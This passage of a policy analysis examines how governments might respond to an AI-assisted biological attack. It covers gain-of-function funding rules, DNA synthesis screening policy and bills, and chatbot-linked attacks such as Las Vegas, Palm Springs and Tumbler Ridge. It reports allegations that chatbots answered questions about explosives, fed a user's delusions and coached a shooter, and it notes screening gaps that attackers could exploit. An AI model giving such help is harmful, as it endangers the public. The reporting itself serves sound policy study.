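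Political appointees have claimed more than the agencies have. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released the January 2025 memo with a letter dated 16 June 2026, which lists seven other agencies that withheld material (ODNI, 2026). Two days later its director, Tulsi Gabbard, published a separate set of documents under the title *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) noted that nobody had independently verified those documents.

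### How the origin became a party matter

In the summer of 2021, Republicans and Democrats differed little on whether the virus had come from a laboratory. A Politico-Harvard survey found that 59 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of Democrats thought it had, according to The Week's *52 percent of Americans believe COVID-19 came from a lab*. Bob Blendon, the professor who designed the survey, said his polls usually found a big split. By March 2023, YouGov found that 85 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats thought a laboratory origin was definitely or probably true. In a later poll reported by Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, the figures were 81 and 40 per cent. The gap between the parties had grown from 7 points to 41, although the pollsters worded their questions differently and each party's sample was fairly small.

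Trust in scientists has also split by party. In a Pew Research Center survey from late 2024, 88 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. Suspicion of officials is less partisan. Rasmussen Reports (2026) found in May that 78 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats thought it at least somewhat likely that US officials had helped cover up China's role.

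Many Democrats also suspect that the virus came from a laboratory or that its origins were covered up, so the parties have argued largely about whom to blame. Republicans blamed Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for 38 years and became the face of the government's response. Conservatives who resented lockdowns and mask rules already disliked him. His institute is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which for years gave grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. EcoHealth spent some of the money on work with a Wuhan laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses.

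Much of the argument about whether Fauci lied to Congress depends on how broadly gain-of-function research is defined. Some people use the term only for the riskiest experiments, which could make a potential pandemic germ spread more easily or cause worse disease. Fauci says he was using this narrow definition when he denied that his agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. He also says it would be "molecularly impossible" for the viruses in the experiments it did fund there to have become the pandemic virus. A Republican-led House subcommittee that investigated in 2024 found no evidence linking him to wrongdoing.

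Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has pursued Anthony Fauci for years. In July 2026 Paul released more than a thousand pages of Fauci's diary and summoned him before the Senate Homeland Security committee, which Paul chairs. Fauci refused to answer more than 100 questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, according to Reuters' *Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment at Rand Paul-led US Senate COVID hearing* (2026). The committee's Democrats called the hearing a "partisan exercise" (Gungor, 2026, *Anthony Fauci repeatedly invokes Fifth Amendment at contentious COVID-19 US Senate hearing*). More than 150 scientists signed a letter asking Congress to end the "witch-hunts". The administration had announced its ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research the day before the hearing, so the public learned of the new policy during the fight over Fauci's reputation.

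### From review to prohibition

Federal oversight of risky experiments began before the pandemic. The news in 2011 that teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets caused alarm and pushed officials to act. A 2012 policy made federal agencies review research they funded on a short list of agents. A 2014 policy gave universities part of the responsibility for review, and 2017 guidance added a further review for projects likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. The Biden administration combined and widened these systems in a 2024 policy that was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Both parties had therefore supported closer review.

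President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, a few weeks after the White House put up a web page presenting the laboratory leak as the true origin of COVID-19. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and of life sciences research by foreign entities in countries of concern, such as China. It also called for new rules on screening synthetic DNA orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that the order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. NIH issued its first instructions to researchers two days after the order, but the replacement policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

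Paul wanted Congress to go further. His Risky Research Review Act, which he introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would create an independent board that could stop federal agencies from funding high-risk life sciences research. A later president could cancel Trump's order but would need Congress to abolish the board. The July 2026 policy rests on the order, and its drafters acknowledged in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would need further legislation.

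The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) works through the conditions attached to federal money.

- **Prohibited research.** Agencies may not fund an experiment that aims at any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. An independent federal panel reviews borderline projects, and agencies may fund only those that fall outside the ban.
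- **Research abroad.** Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or by listed institutions and people outside the United States. Other foreign laboratories must meet American safety standards.
- **Duties of institutions.** Universities and companies that take federal life sciences money must check all their life sciences research, including privately funded projects. They must set up a review committee of at least five experts, train researchers every year and name an official to certify applications. Researchers who find that they may have strayed into prohibited work must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.
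- **Penalties.** An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as the employer's.

Recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This wording exposes them to liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, so a university's own employees could enforce the policy.

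Most of the seven categories were more than 20 years old. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces them to the Fink Report of 2004, in which a National Research Council committee proposed closer review of experiments that could aid bioterrorists. This fits Kingdon's theory that a crisis favours proposals that specialists have already drafted. But the policy window opened more than five years after the pandemic began, and only after an election had changed who controlled the White House. No decisive evidence about the virus had emerged in that time.

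### Would the policy have prevented the pandemic?

If the virus came from an animal market, the policy would have made no difference. If it came from a laboratory, the ban on funding work in countries of concern would have cut off American money, but a Chinese laboratory could have continued with Chinese money. The ban on gain-of-function research would not have applied to a researcher who caught an unaltered virus from a bat, and in 2023 almost all the US agencies doubted that anyone had engineered the virus.

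Scientists have objected mainly to how broad the policy is. The American Society for Microbiology said it would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wants the government to pay for safer facilities and better training instead. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The earlier policies relied mainly on lists of agents, so researchers could usually look up whether a project was covered. Under the new policy, officials ask what relevant experts would expect an experiment to produce with "non-trivial likelihood". Reasonable scientists will disagree about such predictions, and with five years of funding at stake, many may avoid useful work near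 the boundary.

The administration replies that the policy leaves room for vaccines, treatments and international collaboration, and allows faster reviews in emergencies. Bhattacharya (2026), the NIH's director, argued in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that banned experiments could significantly endanger American lives. Not all scientists oppose him. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised risky experiments, called the oversight of borderline cases excellent because no list can cover everything that biology will make possible. He has a point that lists are always out of date, but people can see from a list what they may not do, which matters more when the penalties are this heavy.

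### After an AI-assisted incident

If people fell ill before the police knew of a plot, officials would first have to decide whether the outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made more than 700 people ill. Health officials at first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and it took about a year to establish that the outbreak was an attack. An attacker's use of a chatbot might go unnoticed for as long.

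In the meantime, Republicans would have a ready explanation, since they have spent years arguing that reckless scientists caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The officials they appointed could extend their existing policy on research. A federal working group is already exploring rules for privately funded research, and in August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed to widen its biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biohazards. A president can tighten the conditions on research grants without Congress, but binding duties on private AI companies would probably need a new law.

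The July policy exempts purely computational research, including work that uses software to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. OSTP will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The administration chose monitoring even though its AI Action Plan had warned in 2025 that AI could help malicious actors make pathogens, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out. This light treatment of AI is only weak evidence of how the administration would treat AI developers after an attack, because conditions on research grants would not cover most of the developers' work.

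A plot recorded in chat logs would be easier to investigate than the origin of COVID-19. The records that might settle the pandemic's origin are in China, whose government has declined to share them. If an American used a commercial chatbot to plan an attack, the police could seize his laptop and get a warrant for the company's records. Within days they might have dated conversations showing his intentions and the model's answers. The public would still argue about how much the answers had helped, but not about whether there had been a plot. Even partisans would struggle to present Scenario A, the foiled toxin plot, as a laboratory accident.

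The logs would not show where the plotter had learned to handle the agent, and they would not always show where he got it. If he had trained at a federally funded university, Republicans could treat the case as another failure of scientific oversight and the chatbot as secondary. Stricter conditions on research grants would not have applied to him if he had worked alone at home, as in Scenario A.

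## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

American officials have linked synthesis screening to AI more closely than any other control on physical materials. In 2026 the White House backed screening with verification and penalties for the first time, and the heads of several leading AI companies asked Congress to make it mandatory. No biological attack prompted either step. If one happened now, lawmakers would already have much of a screening policy to work from.

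### What the companies sell and how they check orders

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of units called nucleotides. A synthesis company receives a sequence of these units as a text file, builds the molecule and ships it to the customer. Scientists use such molecules to develop vaccines and study genes. A benchtop synthesizer makes them in the customer's laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequences unless the machine sends them out for checking.

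Screening has four steps. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the first three from the point of view of a DNA maker that already does them.

1. **Comparing the sequence.** Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous one is called a "sequence of concern".
2. **Checking the customer.** The company confirms who the buyer is and whether the buyer's institution is genuine.
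3. **Following up.** When the software finds a sequence of concern, staff ask what it is for. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.
4. **Reporting and keeping records.** The company tells the authorities about an order it cannot explain, and keeps its records in case investigators need them.

Nearly every order is harmless, so most of the work of screening goes into false alarms. As a made-up example, suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker, and its software flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff must look into about 1,000 innocent orders to find the attacker's. More sensitive software would miss fewer dangerous orders but create more work. Gammack says that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the business.

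Comparing orders with a database also works best when a threat resembles something scientists already know. Gammack warns that AI can help design sequences that look unfamiliar but keep a dangerous function. A model could therefore both advise a plotter and make the supplier's check less reliable.

### From a newspaper's order to federal policy

In 2002, scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA. By the middle of the decade, private firms were writing software that synthesis companies could use voluntarily to screen orders. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American practice since then as "a progression of reactive steps" by government and industry.

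In June 2006 the Guardian reported the best-known test of the system. One of its journalists had ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA online and had it delivered to a home address in London. The piece was 78 nucleotides long and harmless, and the supplier had not realised what it was making. Like Larry Wayne Harris's plague order in 1995, the purchase showed that a private person could get something alarming by post. But Congress was working on a terrorism bill when Harris was arrested, and in 2006 there was no similar bill that could be used to respond.

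The first US guidance on screening, issued in 2010, was voluntary. Much of the argument was about how to screen. The Department of Health and Human Services favoured a "Best Match" approach, in which software looks only at the closest match in a database of known sequences. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, instead had a person assess the full list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The department's approach gave companies a definite rule, but scientists objected that one automatic result was not enough to base a decision on. Officials acknowledged the criticism but said they would struggle to write clear criteria for when a person should take over.

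Concern about AI led the federal government to turn the advice on screening into a condition of funding. In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the White House science office, OSTP, to write a screening framework. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) called screening an "effective, targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies. Scientists with federal life sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework.

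The framework asked suppliers to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides but let them choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). Makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers had to assess their customers, track machines that changed hands, and sell the machines' special chemicals only to legitimate users. Stricter terms were due on 13 October 2026.

Biden's order had also required companies building the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The screening framework produced under Biden's order remained in place. That May, in Executive Order 14292, Trump told officials to replace the framework with one that was easier to enforce.

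Officials missed their deadline for updating the screening framework by 15 months. They had promised an update on the health department's official page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, and suppliers had to guess how much of the old text still applied. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) pointed out in Law360, a legal news service, that companies would soon have to flag sequences based on what they do as well as what they resemble. Officials had promised guidance to make this workable but had not issued it.

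### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The policy phases in over 340 days and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, sets out the policy's main terms.

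- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers".
- **Orders.** Certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers.
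- **Records and reports.** Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns that they cannot resolve.
- **Benchtop machines.** A new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST will set the conditions for limited offline use.
- **Testing.** NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary. Suppliers previously vouched for themselves.
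- **Penalties.** These closely follow the research policy of July 2026. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years and risk liability under the False Claims Act.

The piece of DNA that the Guardian ordered was 78 nucleotides long, shorter than the 200-nucleotide stretches in the 2024 framework but long enough for the new check. The policy would still not have covered the purchase, because the journalist was not spending a federal grant.

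*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary, reports that three American specialists told *Science* the policy was worthwhile but limited. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried about very short orders and about buyers who split a purchase among suppliers, and he expected a heavy workload for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule on synthesizers applies to new machines, while many older ones are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it.

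Gronvall also said that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch, and she wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Some of the strongest campaigners for screening share her caution. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), writing for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, celebrate the policy. But they say that technical advances have already forced them to change their strategy, and that screening might one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

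### Buyers without federal money

The new policy applies to federally funded buyers. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it is unlikely to apply to a terrorist's order. Officials are supposed to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may decide it is simpler to screen everyone. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and may attract the buyers who most want to avoid it.

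Other countries have similar gaps. In Britain, the science ministry's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* is voluntary. The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 2025 goes further and would place binding duties on sellers of synthetic DNA in the EU. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so if only America had rules, a determined buyer could order from elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards.

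### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can extend the duty to every buyer in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton (R-Arkansas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced the leading bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. The bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), covers anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids, or sells synthesis equipment, to people in the United States.

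| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal life sciences money | Those with federal life sciences money | Everyone in the United States |
| Shortest stretch to check | 200 nucleotides, with stricter terms due in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Proof of compliance | Suppliers vouched for themselves | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | Audits and surprise tests |
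| Main penalty | Loss of federally funded customers | Loss of funding for up to five years, False Claims Act liability | Civil damages of up to $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status in November 2026 | Replaced | Phasing in until October 2027 | Not enacted |

The Senate bill would also address Esvelt's worry that a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Suppliers would submit information about suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect split purchases without exposing customers' secrets. The Attorney General could sue violators, and the Commerce Department would have to review its rules at least every two years. The sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy, which the bill also orders.

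Less is public about the House's rival bill, H.R. 10197. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026), an entry in an online bill tracker, says that the bill was introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill's stated purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it might apply to exports, unlike S. 3741. It is probably the House bill that ChinaTalk attributes to August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and describes as narrower than the Senate's. The tracker's entry lists no enforcing agency or penalty.

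NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would write the rules and NIST would test the screeners, much as in S. 3741. The merged law would apply to every supplier, reseller and machine maker, whether its customers were American or foreign. In April, the American Institute of Physics tracker *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) showed no action on S. 3741 since its introduction, and neither bill had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI aims to have a law passed early in the next Congress.

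A more modest bill has got further, passing from the House to the Senate in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026) would support screening standards without requiring suppliers to screen. It would give NIST $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to BillTrack50, and set up a consortium of companies, academics and non-profits to agree on good practice. The November policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so whether the verification happens on time could depend on this money.

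California legislators have proposed their own screening requirement in Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits them for acting but fears that buyers could easily get around rules that vary from state to state.

### The AI companies' letter

On 3 June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking legislators to make screening mandatory, according to *Open Letter* (2026) in GEN, a biotechnology trade publication. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI signed it. The head of Google DeepMind also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a think tank that organised the letter with the Institute for Progress.

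The signatories said that a lack of knowledge has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and warned that AI might change this. They asked Congress to require screening of orders and synthesis equipment sales. They also wanted suppliers to keep detailed records of customers and their purchases for use in investigations. Mint quotes Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation, who described the request as "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial".

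The argument for the letter is that screening works wherever a plotter gets his advice. A developer rule would do little about someone who used an open model on his own computer, a foreign chatbot or a textbook, but he would still face screening if he had to order DNA. ChinaTalk calls synthesis providers one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. Suppliers are also easier to inspect than conversations, and refusing to make a piece of DNA raises fewer free speech problems than refusing to answer a question.

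A less generous reading is that the heads of AI companies told Congress their products might make biological weapons easier to obtain, then asked it to regulate DNA synthesis providers instead. ChinaTalk counts screening's small effect on AI development as an advantage, "since the burden falls primarily on synthesis providers rather than model developers". A critic could quote the same line against the AI companies.

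Support from DNA companies weakens this criticism. Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which both make synthetic DNA, signed the letter, and Gammack says that responsible firms want national standards with real consequences for those that ignore them. These firms already pay for screening, and a law would make their competitors pay too, so they have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, among the risks. Still, it is hard to argue that AI companies have pushed this burden onto DNA suppliers when the leading suppliers have asked for it.

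*In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a letter whose signatories include AI executives, asks for rules that would be incomplete, because screening cannot stop an attack that uses no synthetic DNA. The letter is also poor evidence of what the executives think about rules on AI developers. Its signatories described themselves in the opening as having "a wide range of views on how to approach AI policy", and such a group could agree on DNA orders much more easily than on limits for AI models. The executives may have meant the letter as a first step toward developer rules or as a substitute for them, and their response to an attack would show which.

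### Screening in the three scenarios

Even perfect screening by every DNA supplier in the world would do nothing in Scenario A, the foiled toxin plot, because the plotter ordered no DNA.

Scenario B, in which a firm spots a dangerous sequence and calls the police, is the case for which officials designed screening. The weak point is the customer's choice of supplier. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 are that more than 80 per cent of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90 per cent correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90 per cent applied to the suppliers that screen, and an attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance of catching him would be

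0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

or a little under three in four. If he knew which suppliers did not screen, it would be zero. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep outsiders from working out who might let an order through. S. 3741 would address the problem more directly by leaving no lawful supplier in the American market that does not screen.

In Scenario C, the small attack in which experts dispute the chatbot's role, screening and its records would have helped only if the attacker used synthetic DNA rather than taking the agent from nature or a laboratory's freezer. If he did, the records might be more useful than the screening itself. Investigators could ask suppliers who had ordered a particular sequence in the past eight years, much as the FBI wanted a list of laboratories holding anthrax in 2001. They could then learn how he got his materials while experts were still arguing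 about the chatbot.

### What a ready bill does to other proposals

Kingdon's theory of policy windows suggests that lawmakers would turn to S. 3741 after an AI-assisted attack, whether or not it fitted the facts of that attack. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and many DNA makers and AI executives want a law like it. A senator who voted for it could tell voters that Congress had acted on AI and bioweapons, and an AI company could add that it had asked for such a law in June 2026. Senators unsure about a bill regulating AI developers would then have a respectable reason to wait and see whether the first law worked, which could keep the developer bill from passing.

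The record since 2023 gives this argument some support. Two presidents who disagreed about AI regulation both tightened screening, and Trump's AI Action Plan presented it as a critical safeguard, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Over the same period, the one federal rule on AI developers in Biden's order disappeared. But Trump opposed that rule for other reasons and would probably have ended it even if nobody had proposed screening DNA, so this doesn't prove that screening displaced the rule.

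After the anthrax letters, however, Congress passed the ready-made possession offences in October 2001 and still went on to pass a much larger law in June 2002. Members of Congress try to add provisions to bills that are sure to pass, so a member who wanted AI companies to report dangerous conversations might try to attach that duty to a screening bill. The bill's supporters would then have to accept the addition or risk losing a bill they had all agreed on. But the extra provisions in 2002 mostly offered money or extended familiar kinds of regulation, and a duty on AI developers would meet more organised opposition.

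Whether a screening bill would crowd out developer rules depends largely on how the attack happened. Crowding out is most likely in Scenario B, where screening has just worked in public. In Scenario A, the mismatch between the bill and the attack would be easy to explain on television, and sponsors of developer rules would have a good argument that Congress was fixing the wrong thing. Congress might still pass the screening bill, but would find it harder to present as a complete answer.

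If Congress passed S. 3741 before any attack, lawmakers could not offer it as their response afterwards. They could lower the length threshold or raise the penalties, but these would be small changes to announce after people had died. AI developers would then stand out as the part of the chain with the fewest federal duties. AI executives who helped pass a screening law now would make one kind of attack less likely, but they would also remove a response lawmakers could turn to after an attack, one that might otherwise draw attention away from AI companies.

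## Bombings and shootings planned with chatbots

People have already consulted chatbots before bombings and shootings. How governments treated AI companies after those attacks is the closest evidence of what they would do after a biological attack. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, 2026).

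### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Local police announced within a week that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the sheriff called it the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only information already on the internet. The case led to no known rule on AI developers.

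On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four people. The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025) describes the federal case against Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's belief that having children is wrong. Prosecutors accused Park of plotting with Bartkus for more than a year and sending him 90 pounds of ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertiliser and explosives. They also said the two men had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. The newspaper did not name the chatbot's maker.

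Park had started buying large amounts of the chemical in October 2022, according to the complaint. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, so a chatbot is unlikely to have given him the idea, although it may have helped him later. He died in a federal jail in June 2025, and no court examined how much the answers had mattered.

Officials responded to the Palm Springs bombing by prosecuting someone for supplying material. Congress had told the Department of Homeland Security in 2007 to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, and the department proposed rules in 2011 but never finished them. The bombing did not visibly revive the rules, even though they fitted the attack unusually well. This is a counterexample to the idea that a crisis will turn a ready-made proposal into law.

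In November 2025 the House passed August Pfluger's Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to report every year on how terrorist groups use generative AI, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The bill places no requirements on AI companies, and the committee did not present it as a response to a particular attack. The Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, when Pfluger asked for a further study, MeriTalk reported. In June 2026 Senator Rick Scott introduced a Senate version that would also make the reports public, according to his office's *Sen. Rick Scott Introduces Legislation to Track Terrorist Organizations* (2026).

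In a different kind of near-miss, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, went to Miami International Airport in September 2025 to destroy a truck that he believed was carrying a humanoid robot. No truck appeared, and he killed himself soon afterwards. His family is suing Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot fed his delusions and sent him there, The New Republic reported. Google said that the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models are not perfect. If the family is right, testing whether a model gives out dangerous technical information would have missed the danger, because Gavalas had not asked for help with an attack.

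### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). Two other people were hurt, according to Global News' *B.C. calls social media ban for kids ‘promising’* (2026).

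Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after staff reviewed it. Staff decided that the conversations did not meet the company's threshold for telling the police. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting.

The company then changed its practice. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026), an opinion piece by a cybersecurity expert, summarises a letter in which OpenAI told federal ministers that under its revised protocol it would refer the same account to the police. OpenAI also disclosed that it had later found a second account and passed it on. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised. In the same week, OpenAI promised in a post on community safety to notify law enforcement when conversations pointed to an "imminent and credible" risk to others. The New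 Republic objected that OpenAI alone defines those words and has given the public little idea of how it chose them.

On 10 June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would give social media and AI chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, which a new regulator would oversee. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk that their products encourage violence, and would need a crisis protocol for users who express a wish to hurt themselves or others. These requirements would fully count as rules on AI developers. The regulator would take about 18 months to set up, according to Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*.

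C-34 would not require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user, which OpenAI had failed to do. Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, had asked for a national reporting threshold. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, answered that OpenAI already had a reporting protocol and had made "an egregious human error". His reasoning is odd, because a company misjudging a case under its own threshold is a fair argument for a legal one. But Bruno points out that a duty to report every disturbing conversation could overwhelm the police and expose many harmless people.

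On September 21, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have warned the police. Families and survivors have brought their own claims. The magazine Mother Jones then reported conversations in which ChatGPT had allegedly coached the shooter. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but did not make clear whether he meant C-34 or something new. Sharma wanted changes to the Criminal Code as well. The justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applied to technology companies as it does to any others, and Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that existing offences and C-34 would be enough.

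| Response to Tumbler Ridge | Who was behind it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for telling the police about users | OpenAI | In force, voluntary |
| Duty to reduce harmful chatbot output, crisis protocols | Federal government (C-34) | In a House of Commons committee |
| Legal threshold for reporting threats | British Columbia | Not in C-34 as introduced |
| Changes to the Criminal Code | British Columbia | Not in C-34, which does not amend the Code |
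| Damages | British Columbia, families and survivors | Before the courts |

Ten months after the shooting, Canada had a voluntary change and a bill but no law. It is hard to say how far the shooting led to the bill, because the government already wanted a law of this type. It had introduced an online harms bill aimed at social media in 2024, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The new bill's chatbot duties are stronger evidence of the shooting's influence, since they deal with something the shooter did. But they also deal with suicide, and the mother of a young Montreal woman who had confided in ChatGPT before killing herself sued OpenAI the same month.

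Parliament has spent much of its time on another part of the bill, a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which does not cover chatbots. In October, members debated for days how the ban would work and how companies would verify ages (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). At the committee in November, a paediatrician urged members to pass the bill quickly, and she and other witnesses talked about bullying, sexual extortion and overdoses (CityNews, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). Conservatives warned of censorship. Miller told reporters on 1 December that he was open to reasonable amendments (Head Topics, *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns*, 2026). He had mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill in committee, but as one of several harms (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*,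 2026).

C-34 probably would not have stopped the shooter. OpenAI had already banned her, but she had a second account. A crisis protocol might have steered her towards help. A call to the police in June 2025 might have done more, but nobody knows what officers would have found or been able to do.

### The Montreal arrest

In late August 2026 the RCMP arrested a Montreal youth suspected of planning to attack a school. Nobody was hurt. Police alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning and had posted threats on Telegram, a messaging service, according to Global News' *Montreal youth accused of using AI to plot school attack*. The FBI had passed on intelligence a few weeks earlier, but the police statement did not explain how the FBI had learned of him. It also did not name the AI product, so no company had to answer questions about it. Police had not laid charges at that point and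 were seeking a peace bond, a court order that restricts what a person may do without a conviction.

Someone may have reported the youth because companies had become quicker to refer users, but there is no public evidence of this. If a company did help, voluntary reporting worked in this case, but the company could not easily publicize that during the investigation.

### The Government Accountability Office's test

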